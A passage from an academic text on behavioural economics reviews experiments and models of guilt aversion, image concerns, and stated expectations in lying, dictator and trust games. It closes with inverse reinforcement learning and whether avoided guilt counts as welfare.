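The image model seems to do worse in a double-blind version of the experiment, in which nobody could connect a report with the person who made it. Taken literally, the model predicts that everyone will then report a 5, but the reports did not differ significantly from the usual ones. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg reply that other experimenters did find effects of anonymity, and that a player might care what an onlooker would conclude if there were one. The second reply protects the theory but makes it harder to test. It also brings the theory close to Fischbacher and Heusi's own explanation, that people want to keep a favourable opinion of themselves.

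### When the audience sees the roll

Showing the audience the roll is a better test. Perceived and actual cheating are then the same, so a player who rolls x and exaggerates to y gets utility y − θ·(y − x). If θ = 3 and he rolled a 2, telling the truth gives him a utility of 2, and reporting a 5 gives him 5 − 3·(5 − 2) = −4. Players with θ above 1 tell the truth and those with θ below 1 report a 5, so partial lying disappears.

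In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (2018), Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel had participants draw a random number and paid them according to the number they reported. More of them lied partially when the experimenter couldn't check the draw than when she could. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg also cite work by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, who found that observability strongly affected what people reported. A direct aversion to lying can't explain these results on its own, because it would be the same whether or not anyone was watching.

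Gneezy and colleagues' model combines a direct cost with an image concern. The image concern also takes a different form, since the player cares how likely the audience thinks it is that he lied, not how much it thinks he cheated. In a simplified version, a liar's utility is

y − k − θ × (probability that the audience assigns to a lie),

where k is the direct cost. An honest player's utility is the same without k.

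Suppose k = 1, θ = 3, and the player rolled a 0. The audience thinks that 60% of reported fives and 20% of reported fours are lies. Reporting a 5 is worth 5 − 1 − 1.8 = 2.2 to him and reporting a 4 is worth 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 2.4, so he reports a 4. If the audience sees the roll, it knows when he lies. Reporting a 5 is then worth 1 and reporting a 4 is worth 0, so a partial lie no longer has an advantage.

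Both models predict that partial lying will disappear when the audience sees the roll, but they differ on who will still lie. In Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, a person's choice between honesty and reporting a 5 doesn't depend on the roll. In the simplified version of the combined model, the player above lies if he rolled a 0 but not if he rolled a 3, because lying after a 3 would gain him only 2.

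A direct dislike of lying also fills a gap in the pure image model. When the audience can't see the roll, every report in the table has a payoff of 0 for everyone, including someone who rolled a 5. He gains nothing by telling the truth, but the equilibrium holds only if he does. If people also dislike lying, some more than others, those who mind it least will lie and the rest will have a reason to be honest.

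Gneezy and colleagues also found that partial lying became more common when the highest number was less likely to come up. Concern for one's image can explain this. If only one person in a hundred draws the top number, reporting it looks suspicious even if few people lie, so someone tempted to lie has more reason to choose a less conspicuous number.

### Paying to keep someone ignorant

If people are generous partly to avoid a bad opinion, some should be willing to pay to prevent that opinion from forming. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this with a dictator game at Carnegie Mellon University. Forty dictators decided how to divide 10 dollars with a receiver who didn't yet know about the game. They then got a surprise offer to take 9 dollars and leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never hear about the game.

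Nobody who cares only about how much money each person gets should accept the offer, because a selfish dictator could keep 10 dollars and a kinder one could keep 9 and give away 1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators accepted.

The dictators who took the 9 dollars might have wanted to escape a difficult decision, or assumed that the experimenters wanted them to take the offer. Dana and colleagues ran a second experiment, with a version in which the receiver would never learn about the game, whether or not the dictator took the offer. Any gift came with a note that described it as an additional payment and thanked the receiver for his time. Only 1 of 24 dictators took the 9 dollars in this version, compared with 9 of 21 in a repeat of the original. A wish to avoid deciding or to please the experimenters should have had the same effect in both versions, so it seems that dictators took the offer mainly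 because of what the receiver would otherwise know.

Across the two standard versions, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something took the exit. Those 17 planned gifts are poor evidence that the dictators cared about the receiver's welfare. But some people probably did care, because 13 of the 24 dictators in the private version still gave money to someone who would never know where it came from. In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) used a similar design to separate concern for others from the wish to be well thought of. Their recipients didn't know they were part of an experiment.

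It is less clear whether the people who left were avoiding guilt or a bad opinion. Dana and colleagues interpret their results in terms of the receiver's expectations, using a formula much like the taxi passenger's. If a receiver who knew about the game would expect 5 dollars, and the dictator's sensitivity to his expectations is 0.5, keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 to her and giving 5 dollars is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. But a dictator who would pay more than a dollar to avoid looking selfish would also leave.

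The timing fits an image concern slightly better than guilt aversion. Receivers heard about the game only after the dictator had decided, so they had no earlier expectation for her to disappoint. Still, she may have imagined a receiver reading the rules and hoping for half.

### Chance as cover

Concern for image can also help explain why so many dictators give exactly half. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, assume that people like money, care about fairness to different degrees, and want others to think they care about it a lot.

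A concern for fairness alone may not produce equal splits. Suppose a dictator gives away a fraction x of the money and her utility is (1 − x) − t·(x − 1/2)², where t is how much she cares about fairness. Her best gift is 1/2 − 1/(2t). Out of 20 dollars, she gives 8 if t = 5 and 9.80 if t = 50, but never exactly 10, because she values the last few cents more than removing the tiny inequality that remains. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can produce an equal split because each extra cent of inequality adds the same penalty, however close the shares are to equal. Andreoni and Bernheim find this assumption awkward.

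When people also want to look fair, those who care more about fairness give more to distinguish themselves from those who care less. Giving more signals fairness only up to one half, since going beyond that makes the division unequal again. The most fair-minded people therefore all give half. Nobody gives slightly less than half, because the damage to their image would outweigh the money saved.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the theory by giving dictators an excuse for giving little. They recruited 120 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and paired each dictator with a recipient to split 20 dollars. With a known probability, chance overruled the dictator and gave the recipient either a small amount or all but that amount, with equal likelihood. The small amount was 0 for some pairs and 1 dollar for others. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and what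 their recipients got, but not whether chance had intervened.

The 1-dollar version is more revealing because few people would otherwise give 1 dollar. The table shows what dictators chose when the decision was theirs.

| Probability that chance decides | Gave nothing | Gave exactly 1 dollar | Gave half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 3% | 69% |
| 75% | 10% | 48% | 34% |

When the small amount was 0, nobody gave 1 dollar at any probability, and more dictators gave nothing instead. Dictators thus matched whichever small amount chance might have chosen, even when it was 1 dollar and they could have kept all 20.

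Simple guilt doesn't easily explain this. With a 75% probability of intervention, chance alone gives the recipient 7.50 dollars on average, so he has no obvious reason to expect less than before. Guilt from blame is a better candidate, since it also depends on whom the recipient holds responsible. Fairness can't explain the gifts of 1 dollar, because the dictator knew the choice was hers and could have split the money equally.

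Each dictator made choices at all four probabilities, so some may have noticed what was changing and responded to it. Andreoni and Bernheim also stressed in the instructions that everyone would see the results, to strengthen image concerns, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary, anonymous experiments.

### Hidden betrayals and identifiable givers

In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox varied what player 1 learns at the end of a trust game. More people in player 2's role betrayed player 1 when the experimenters obscured the betrayal than when they revealed it, although the monetary payoffs were identical. Li and Cox attribute this to concern for the other person's pain at being betrayed. Player 2 might hide a betrayal to spare player 1's feelings, but she might also do so to protect her own reputation. An experiment could separate the two motives by revealing the betrayal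 to an onlooker but never to player 1.

Regner (2021), in *What's Behind Image?*, varied who could see a gift. In the experiment, 240 students in Jena played either a dictator game or a trust game, in which one person divided 20 euros with another while a third had nothing at stake. The averages below combine the two games.

| What others could learn | Average amount given |
|---|---|
| The recipient sees the amount, but there is a 50% chance that a computer replaced the giver's choice with a random one | €3.77 |
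| The recipient sees the amount | €5.37 |
| The third person also sees the amount, but not who gave it | €6.37 |
| The third person also sees the amount and can identify the giver | €7.32 |

The first and last averages differ significantly from the second, which is the ordinary case, but the third does not. An anonymous observer may therefore have little effect, while one who can recognize the giver has a larger effect.

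Regner attributes the low gifts in the first row to self-image, because people can use the computer as an excuse to themselves. But the recipient can't tell whether the giver or the computer chose the amount, so the giver also has less reason to worry about the recipient's opinion, as in Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment.

A week earlier, participants had filled in a questionnaire about how prone they were to guilt and shame. Those more prone to guilt gave more in the ordinary case, but not when the computer provided an excuse. Those more prone to shame gave more only when the third person could identify them. This fits the distinction between private guilt and concern for other people's opinions. However, the questionnaire is partly based on that distinction, because all its guilt questions describe private misdeeds and all its shame questions describe public ones.

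## Stating expectations in order to influence others

The guilt-prone taxi passenger gives whatever she thinks the driver expects, so a driver who knows this would like her to think he expects a lot. The psychologists Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton, whose work inspired the economists' guilt formula, found many cases of similar behavior outside the laboratory, in which people made others feel guilty to get their way.

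### Why a stated expectation is hard to believe

Suppose that half of all drivers expect a tip of 3 dollars and half expect 6, depending on what earlier passengers gave them. Each driver can tell the passenger what he expects before she tips, and her guilt sensitivity θ is 1.5. If she believed every driver, she would give 6 dollars to anyone who said 6, so the drivers who expect 3 would say 6 too. She therefore learns nothing from what they say, still thinks 3 and 6 are equally likely, and tips 3. Drivers who do expect 6 get only 3 because they can't prove it.

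This argument assumes that the driver's expectation doesn't depend on what he says. But if he says he expects 6, and knows that she will believe him and tip 6, then he really does expect 6. Stating an expectation can therefore make it true, unlike stating the length of the journey. He could make an expectation of 10 true in the same way, though, so this doesn't explain why he would ever ask for less.

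A passenger is more likely to believe a driver's stated expectation if he couldn't have gained by exaggerating it. He might show her a record of earlier tips, or a neutral party might tell her what drivers expect. He might also have told someone his expectation without knowing that she would hear about it. Experimenters use this last method to get honest reports of people's beliefs, but it stops working once people learn that their answers are passed on, because they then have a reason to inflate them.

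### Proving how much a selfish choice would hurt

Cardella (2016) tested whether people exploit guilt when they can prove what they say. The experiment involved 444 students at the University of Arizona. In the main version, each pair played a trust game with these payoffs in dollars:

- If player 1 doesn't trust player 2, he gets 6 and she gets 2.
- If he trusts her and she makes the kind choice, he gets 10 and she gets 4.
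- If he trusts her and she makes the selfish choice, she gets 6 and he gets either 0 or 6, with equal probability.

After trusting her, player 1 had an 80% chance of learning how much he would get if she made the selfish choice. He could then show her the amount or keep quiet, but he couldn't lie about it.

Suppose he expected 7 dollars when he trusted her. The selfish choice brings her 2 dollars more, so she is kind if θ times his shortfall is above 2. If she knows the selfish choice would leave him with 0, θ must be above 0.29. If she knows it would leave him with 6, θ must be above 2. If he says nothing, the threshold is in between, because he may not have learned the amount. Even if she thinks that everyone who would get 0 says so, she should expect the amount to be 5 on average, which makes the threshold 1. To exploit her guilt, he should therefore tell her the amount if it is 0 and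 hide it if it is 6.

Showing a 0 made player 2 more likely to be kind. Across the main version and one in which player 1 had no choice about trusting, player 2 was kind 40% of the time after seeing a 0, 11% after seeing nothing and 6% after seeing a 6. But the people in player 1's role didn't take full advantage of this. They showed 70% of the 0s and 60% of the 6s, a difference that could be due to chance. In a questionnaire, those who had hidden a 0 didn't think that revealing it would have made player 2 feel much guiltier. Some of those who revealed a 6 may have wanted to be honest, or hoped that player 2 would reward honesty.

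These results are weak evidence about expectations, though, because the message was about harm. Player 1's expectation when he decided to trust was the same whatever he later learned. If player 2 makes the kind choice, she gives up $2, and player 1 gains $10 if he would otherwise get nothing but only $4 if he would otherwise get $6. An altruist who values each of player 1's dollars at 30 cents would be kind in the first case and selfish in the second, without considering what player 1 expected. Cardella acknowledges that a concern for total payoffs or for the worst-off player could have had the same effect.

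### A neutral party that reports what the group expects

Caria and Fafchamps (2017), in *Expectations, Network Centrality, and Public Good Contributions*, disclosed the expectations themselves. Their participants were 381 male farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra, usually in groups of eight. Each farmer had three 50-rupee notes and decided how many to put into a common pot. One farmer was at the centre of the group, and his contributions benefited all the others. Each of the other farmers' contributions benefited only the contributor and the central farmer. In the sessions with the higher rate of return, each note the central farmer contributed cost him a net 10 rupees and gave each of the others 40.

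Before anyone knew who would be at the centre, the farmers forecast how much the others would contribute in that position. In about half of the sessions, the experimenters wrote the group's average forecast on a whiteboard before the farmers decided what they would give if they were at the centre. When they made their forecasts, the farmers didn't know that anyone would share them.

Disclosure raised the proportion of decisions that matched the group's expectation by 11.5 percentage points. It did not raise average contributions overall, apparently because about as many farmers had overestimated the group's expectation as had underestimated it. Disclosure did raise contributions by 13% in groups with weak ties outside the experiment, but it had no significant effect in close-knit groups.

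An honest report can therefore lower contributions as well as raise them, which makes it less useful to someone who only wants people to give more. It is also unclear whether the farmers were avoiding guilt. The number on the whiteboard was the group's forecast of what its members would do, so a farmer who wanted to behave like everyone else would have followed it too.

### Expectations that are too high

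A speaker who is believed still has to decide how high an expectation to state. Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017), in *The Limits of Guilt*, ran a dictator game in Innsbruck with 16 euros per pair. They used the menu method, in which each of the 108 dictators chose a gift for every whole-euro guess the recipient might have made. The average gift rose with the guess until the guess reached half of the money, then fell. It peaked at 3.75 euros and was never below 2.50 euros. Across the whole range, the correlation between guess and gift was −0.01.

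The Stockholm experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues, in which each dictator saw only one guess, had a similar pattern.

| Recipient's guess, as a share of the money | Average gift in Stockholm | Average gift in Innsbruck |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Less than 20% | 21.4% | 18.1% |
| 20% to just under 40% | 28.1% | 22.5% |
| 40% or more | 21.5% | 20.5% |

The Stockholm figures come from groups of only 4, 21, 35 and 24 dictators, so the pattern could be due to chance. But the menu can't have caused it, which makes the Innsbruck result more credible.

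The average gift can rise and then fall as the guess increases, even if no individual's gifts do, so Balafoutas and Fornwagner also classified each dictator. Gifts rose with the guess for 18% of them and fell for 20%. Another 20% gave more as the guess rose to a certain point and less after that. Khalmetski and colleagues' theory, in which some people enjoy exceeding expectations, can explain gifts that fall throughout, but it does not easily explain gifts that rise first. Of the remaining dictators, 14% were selfish, 6% always gave the same positive amount and 21% had no clear pattern.

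The results of Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka, mentioned earlier, follow the same pattern, and Regner and Harth (2014) found a similar rise and fall in a trust game.

Balafoutas and Fornwagner suggest that dictators regard very high expectations as illegitimate and punish recipients for asking too much, though they admit they can't be sure. But the recipients were trying to win 12 euros by guessing the average gift, so a high guess was more likely to be a mistake than a demand. Deliberate demands may provoke more resentment. Balafoutas and Fornwagner cite an experiment by Andreoni and Rao (2011) in which recipients could talk to dictators and very large requests could be counterproductive.

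A small change to the guilt formula can represent the role of legitimacy. Suppose the passenger thinks no driver is entitled to expect more than 5 dollars, so she feels guilty only about giving less than 5 dollars or his expectation, whichever is lower. With θ = 1.5, she gives 3 dollars to a driver who expects 3, and 5 dollars to one who expects 6 or 10. Her tip levels off as expectations rise, but it falls only if she also loses sympathy for greedy drivers. For example, if her θ drops below 1 when a driver expects more than 8 dollars, she gives that driver nothing.

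People seem to judge whether an expectation is legitimate partly by comparing it with an equal split. Among the 22 dictators in Innsbruck whose gifts rose and then fell, half had their turning point within a euro of the equal split. A promise may also make an expectation legitimate. Since people seem to respond more to expectations they consider legitimate, someone who wants to influence others may do better by giving a good reason for a moderate expectation than by stating a high one.

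Choosing the right number may gain the recipient little. If a recipient in Innsbruck could have chosen which guess the dictator saw, 8 euros would have earned him the most, but only about 50 cents more than a guess picked at random.

### Trust that costs something

People can also reveal their expectations by giving something up, which is harder to fake than a statement. By the forward-induction argument, a guilt-averse person should be more trustworthy towards someone who turned down a good alternative in order to rely on her.

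Inderst, Khalmetski and Ockenfels tested this in *Sharing Guilt* (2019) with a game between a customer and an advisor who earns more by giving bad advice. The customer can either pay to find out which option is best or rely on the advisor. The right choice is worth 1 to her, and γ is what she has left if she pays for the information, so γ is higher when information is cheaper. She relies on the advisor only if she thinks the chance of honest advice is at least γ.

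Suppose customers' estimates of the chance that the advisor is honest are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When information is expensive (γ = 0.2), those who rely on the advisor put this chance at 60% on average. When it is cheap (γ = 0.8), they put it at 90%. An advisor who gains 0.45 by lying would then be honest if θ is above 0.75 in the first case and above 0.5 in the second. Simple guilt therefore predicts fewer lies when customers have a better alternative.

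In the experiments, advisors lied more when information was cheaper. They correctly anticipated that the customers who still came to them were more trusting, but treated these customers worse. Inderst and colleagues explain this with a model of shared guilt, in which advisors feel less responsible if the customer could easily have protected herself. If the advisor takes 90% of the guilt when information is expensive and 50% when it is cheap, the thresholds become 0.83 and 1, so lying is now more common when information is cheap.

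So a rule that makes product information easier to find could help customers who look it up and harm those who still rely on advice. Inderst and colleagues mention evidence that physicians may become less helpful when they learn that a patient has looked up health information online. Shared guilt might also explain why people in Dufwenberg and Gneezy's lost wallet game didn't return more to partners who had given up more, since those partners had chosen to take the risk.

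### Leaving someone unaware

If high expectations create guilt, a person may want to stop others from forming them. Nielsen and Sebald (2016), in *Simple Unawareness in Dynamic Psychological Games*, give the example of Bob, who is thinking of holding a birthday party the night before Ann's exam. Ann could take the exam on a later date, but Bob is unaware of it.

Bob gets 3 from a party that Ann attends, 1 from a party without her and 2 from no party. Ann gets 4 if she takes the exam the next morning, and 2 if she postpones it and goes to the party. Her guilt sensitivity is above 2.

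If Bob knew about the later date, he would hold the party only if he thought Ann was at least 50% likely to come, so he would expect a payoff of at least 2. If Ann stayed away, he would get 1 and her utility would be at most 4 − θ, which is less than 2. She would therefore go, and Bob, who can work this out, would hold the party.

Since Bob doesn't know about the later date, he assumes that Ann can't come and holds no party. Even if he held one, he would expect a payoff of only 1, so she could stay away without guilt. Ann gets 4 instead of 2 by keeping quiet, while Bob gets 2 instead of 3. Her guilt aversion gives her a reason to hide the later date. A selfish Ann would take the early exam in any case and wouldn't care what Bob knew.

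Ann's silence works better than player 1's silence in Cardella's experiment, where player 2 knew that player 1 might be hiding something and could take this into account. Bob doesn't know there is anything to ask about. But Ann has to be confident that he will never find out, and the formula leaves out any guilt she might feel about misleading a friend.

A guilt-averse person has a reason to conceal that she could have helped, but someone with a reciprocal partner can have a reason to reveal that she could have done harm. In another of Nielsen and Sebald's examples, Ann moves first in a prisoner's dilemma and Bob doesn't realize that she could have defected. If she cooperates, he sees no kindness in it because he thinks she had no alternative, so he defects, however reciprocal he is. If he knew that she could have defected and were sensitive enough to kindness, both would cooperate, so Ann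 would like him to know.

### What a well-meaning adviser should say

Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, ask what an informed person should disclose if, unlike the speakers discussed so far, she cares only about the listener. If the listener's beliefs matter only as a guide to action, she should disclose everything, because better information can't lead to worse decisions on average. But if his beliefs also affect him directly, as when a patient dreads bad news, full disclosure may not be best.

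In their model, the adviser chooses a rule for what to say in each case before she learns the facts. The listener knows the rule, so he draws the right conclusions from what she says and from her silence. She can't hide bad news by reporting only good news, because he would interpret silence as bad news. On average, his beliefs after hearing from her must equal the belief he started with.

One of their examples shows how a listener can dislike information and still need it. He has to guess whether something is true, and he loses more the further his guess is from the truth. Let p be the probability he gives to its being true. His uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. He finds uncertainty comforting and gets k times this amount from it. If he makes the best possible guess, his expected utility is

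(k − 1)·p(1 − p).

Suppose he starts with p = 0.5. With k = 0.4, his utility is −0.15 if the adviser says nothing and 0 if she tells him the truth, so she should tell him even though he dislikes knowing. With k = 1.5, his utility is 0.125 if she says nothing and still 0 if she tells him, so she should keep quiet.

Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that if a listener dislikes information for its own sake, as this one does, the adviser can always do as well as possible by just recommending an action. A doctor could tell a patient to change his diet without telling him the probability that he is ill. The recommendation still conveys some information, because the patient knows when the doctor would make it, but no more than he needs. The result depends on the adviser sharing the listener's interests.

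Some patients like good news but would rather not know about an illness that nobody can treat. The best rule for them may be to recommend the drastic option to some healthy people as well. Suppose 40% of patients are ill, and the doctor tells all of them and a third of the healthy ones to give up smoking for good. A patient who isn't told to quit knows he is healthy, while one who is told has a two-thirds chance of being ill but never learns for certain that he is. The model doesn't include a preference for honesty for its own sake, which would lead many patients to object to such a rule.

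Lipnowski and Mathevet don't discuss guilt, but we can use their approach to work out whether the taxi passenger is better off knowing what the driver expects. Suppose again that θ = 1.5 and the driver is equally likely to expect 3 or 6. If she doesn't know which, she tips 3 and her average utility is 7 − 2.25 = 4.75. If a trustworthy friend tells her, she matches his expectation and gets 7 or 4, an average of 5.50. The driver also gets more on average, so a well-meaning friend should tell her. This assumes that expectations she doesn't know about bother her as much as those she knows about. If she feels guilty only about expectations she is aware of, she may prefer not to ask.

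### What others expect and what they approve of

People can also be wrong about what others approve of, and may act differently when corrected. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands have usually had the final say on whether their wives work. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did.

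In Riyadh, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of men the actual level of support among the participants. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

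Simple guilt can't easily explain this, because no other man stood to receive less than he expected. Concern for image is a better candidate, since a husband who fears disapproval has less reason to worry once he learns that most men agree with him. He may also have taken the other men's opinions as evidence about whether it was a good idea.

The Saudi men learned what others approved of, while the Indian farmers learned what others thought people would do. Caria and Fafchamps worded their instructions so that the farmers would give forecasts instead of demands. Approval and expectation can easily differ. A man's neighbours may approve of wives working and still not expect his wife to look for a job, because few women they know have one. It would be true to tell him that they approve, and this might encourage him to support her, but it would be false to tell him that they expect her to look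 for work.

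## Inferring what people value from choices shaped by expectations

An observer can see how much a taxi passenger tips but not why. If she tips 3 dollars, she may be prone to guilt and think the driver expects 3, or she may always give 3 regardless of what he expects. If she tips nothing, she may not mind letting him down, or she may mind a great deal but think he expects nothing. The table shows what three passengers would give if they knew what the driver expected.

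| Passenger | Driver expects 0 | Driver expects 3 | Driver expects 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong guilt (θ = 1.5) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Weak guilt (θ = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Economists call this an identification problem. Different combinations of preferences and beliefs produce the same tips, so a longer record of similar tips doesn't help distinguish between them.

Asking the passenger what she thinks the driver expects solves part of the problem. If she gives nothing when she thinks he expects 3, her θ is below 1. But if she gives 3 when she thinks he expects 3, she could still be someone who always gives 3. To rule this out, the observer needs to see what she does when the expectation changes for some outside reason.

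Even if we know that guilt is the passenger's only motive, the θ we infer from her tip depends on her beliefs. In the earlier example of an uncertain passenger, a tip of 6 dollars implied a θ of 4, because she thought the driver's expectation could be anywhere from 0 to 8 dollars. If she thought it could be anywhere from 0 to 12, the same tip would imply a θ of 2.

### Putting a price on guilt

*Measuring the Willingness to Pay to Avoid Guilt* (Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel, 2010) estimated θ for the Dutch population, using an internet panel that represents Dutch households and a game similar to the trust minigame. Player A either took a safe outcome or let player B choose between two others. Two more players, C and D, made no choices, but their payoffs depended on what A and B did. The payoffs from B's two options varied from game to game, between 0 and 50 euros, so the researchers could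 see how B traded her own money against A's.

In the first group, 1,078 people in B's role chose and then stated what they thought A expected. In the second, 540 people saw A's actual expectation before choosing. The model gives B's own money a weight of 1, so θ is the number of euros B would give up to reduce A's shortfall by 1 euro. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

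| Source of B's second-order beliefs | Estimated θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by B, taken at face value | 1.43 | 0.99 to 1.87 |
| A's expectation shown to B, same model | 0.56 | 0.14 to 0.98 |
| Stated by B, corrected | 0.39 | −0.11 to 0.88 |
| A's expectation shown to B, corrected model | 0.79 | 0.20 to 1.39 |
| Assumed to be in equilibrium | 0.66 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

The correction deals with the false consensus effect by allowing for the possibility that people who are more prone to guilt also think others expect more of them. The data support this link, and accounting for it reduces the estimate based on stated beliefs by almost three quarters. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that people would pay between 0.40 and 0.80 euros, on average, to avoid letting A down by 1 euro.

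By the thresholds worked out earlier, simple guilt alone would not lead a person in this range to tip. In the trust minigame, someone with θ = 0.8 would share if she thought player 1 expected more than 5, while someone with θ = 0.4 would never strictly prefer to share.

The last estimate in the table uses no belief data. It assumes that A and B both know how likely people in B's role are to choose each option, and that B knows that A knows. But Bellemare and colleagues found that A's expectations were often far from what people in B's role did, and that B's guesses about A's expectations were often wrong too. People in A's role expected B to follow her own interest, while people in B's role thought A expected some consideration. Bellemare and colleagues still regard this equilibrium estimate as a good first approximation because it falls within the range of the others, but the intervals are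 so wide that this agreement is weak support.

A more serious problem is that the model leaves out altruism. Suppose B's selfish option would cost A 10 euros, and A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will choose it. A then expects to lose 5 euros on average, so if B does choose it, A ends up with 5 euros less than he expected. An altruist who values each of A's euros at 30 cents would give up 3 euros to prevent the loss, whatever A expected. Under the model, giving up 3 euros to avoid a 5-euro shortfall implies a θ of 0.6, which is in the middle of the estimated range.

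This might also explain why the Dutch results differ from those of Ellingsen and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between disclosed expectations and choices. Bellemare and colleagues suggest cultural differences. But their estimate depends on both A's monetary loss and A's expectation, so altruism could produce a positive θ even if B ignored what A expected.

The study found no sign that B would pay to avoid disappointing C and D, and θ was not significantly related to age, education or income. The study is less informative about how much θ varies between individuals. The corrected model assumes a bell-shaped distribution with an estimated standard deviation of about 2.4, which implies that around 40% of people have a negative θ and would pay to let A down. Some people may enjoy exceeding low expectations or dislike high ones, but such a large share probably reflects the assumed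 distribution more than the actual preferences of the Dutch population.

### When only the player knows her own θ

In the equilibrium model above, A knows how θ is distributed in the population but doesn't know B's θ. In the private-information model of Attanasi and colleagues, described earlier, people can also differ in what they think others believe about θ.

In the earlier example from that model, player 2 raised her estimate of player 1's expected payoff from 5 to 7.5 after he trusted her. If she then shares, a researcher who asked for her estimate beforehand will conclude that her θ is above 0.8. But she chose based on the estimate of 7.5, so her θ only has to be above 0.53.

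### Are beliefs observable?

Battigalli and Dufwenberg report an objection from economists who believe that only choices reveal preferences. On this view, a belief is part of a mathematical description of someone's choices, not something a researcher can measure, so asking people about their beliefs is pointless. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that this view conflicts with introspection, with the reasons people use language, and with some of the experimental evidence. They compare the view to behaviourism, which most psychologists have abandoned.

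Researchers can observe beliefs through choices. Dufwenberg and Gneezy paid player 2 for accurately guessing player 1's guess. Because her pay depended on her accuracy, which the experimenters could check, economists who trust choices should accept her answer as evidence. Some tests don't need data on beliefs. The die-roll experiments tested a belief-dependent theory by changing whether the audience could see the roll.

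The sceptics are right that stated beliefs can mislead, as the first estimate in the Dutch table did. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether to ask people for their beliefs before or after they choose, whether to ask about one partner or a whole group, and whether to pay for accuracy.

Choices in the game itself can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose an experimenter, without telling player 1, varies how much player 2 gains by grabbing, and player 2 switches from sharing to grabbing when the gain reaches 5. Under simple guilt, θ·E is then 5. This fits θ = 0.5 with an expected payoff of 10, or θ = 1 with an expected payoff of 5. Since player 1 can't expect more than 10, θ must be at least 0.5. Bellemare and Sebald (2019) study the general problem in *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs*.

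### Software that learns preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function, which plays the same role as utility, from what the person does. Software can then use that function to predict or imitate the person in new situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares these methods with similar ones in economics. One application used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery.

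Rawat and Rust warn that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and that choosing between them takes strong assumptions about rewards and beliefs. If the assumptions are wrong, the predictions may fail when conditions change. For example, a self-driving car that learned from city traffic might drive badly in the countryside. In most of these models, a person's beliefs are about what will happen next. They affect how she pursues a goal, but the goal doesn't depend on what anyone expects of her.

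Suppose such software observes a thousand passengers in a city where drivers expect 3 dollars. All of them have θ = 1.5 and tip 3. If the software can represent only tastes for outcomes, it will infer that they like giving 3 dollars, and its predictions will be correct until expectations change. If drivers start to expect 6, passengers will give 6, but the software will still predict 3. If it pays on a passenger's behalf in a country where drivers expect nothing, it will tip 3 dollars when she would have tipped nothing.

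Adding guilt to the list of possible motives isn't enough to identify someone's motive. If the software initially assigns equal probability to guilt and a fixed habit, the probabilities will still be equal after a thousand tips of 3, because both explanations predict all of them. A single tip to a driver known to expect 6 would be more informative.

Paying people to change their behaviour can also reveal their preferences. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns players' utilities by sending them payments and signals. Suppose a passenger with θ = 0.5 thinks the driver expects 3 dollars, and someone offers to refund part of her tip. Once the refund exceeds 50 cents per dollar, her tip jumps from 0 to 3, which reveals both the strength of her motive and the amount she is aiming for. But someone with an equally strong internalized norm of tipping 3 dollars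 would respond the same way. To tell the two apart, the software would still have to observe how they tip when the driver's expectation changes.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, show how a missing motive can distort the rest of a model. They had people choose between two ways of dividing points with another person, varied the amounts widely, and compared 526 utility functions. Leaving out a separate term for altruism made the best function fit much worse, because the terms for inequality had to account for altruism too. With altruism included, about 69% of people disliked being ahead more than they disliked being behind, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the older view came partly from models and games that couldn't separate altruism from a dislike of inequality.

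Their model leaves out expectations, so it could misclassify guilt aversion as altruism or a dislike of being ahead. For future work, they propose inferring guilt aversion with a model in which utility depends on what each player thinks the others believe.

There is little other work from 2025 or 2026 on learning belief-dependent preferences from behaviour. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to repeated public-good games, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) instead adds guilt to the rewards of artificial agents and uses published research on human guilt to set its weight. This made the agents' choices more like people's, but adding guilt to an agent's rewards is a different task from inferring whether guilt affects a particular person's choices.

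### Does avoided guilt count as welfare?

Economists also use estimated preferences to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes that did this and found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher fuel tax, would benefit most citizens. If θ is one of the estimated preferences, someone has to decide whether guilt belongs in such a calculation. The argument for including it goes like this:

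1. People are better off when they get what they are willing to pay for.
2. Guilt-prone people are willing to pay to avoid letting others down.
3. There is no good reason to treat this differently from the other things people pay for.
4. Avoided guilt is therefore a benefit, and a measure of welfare should include it.

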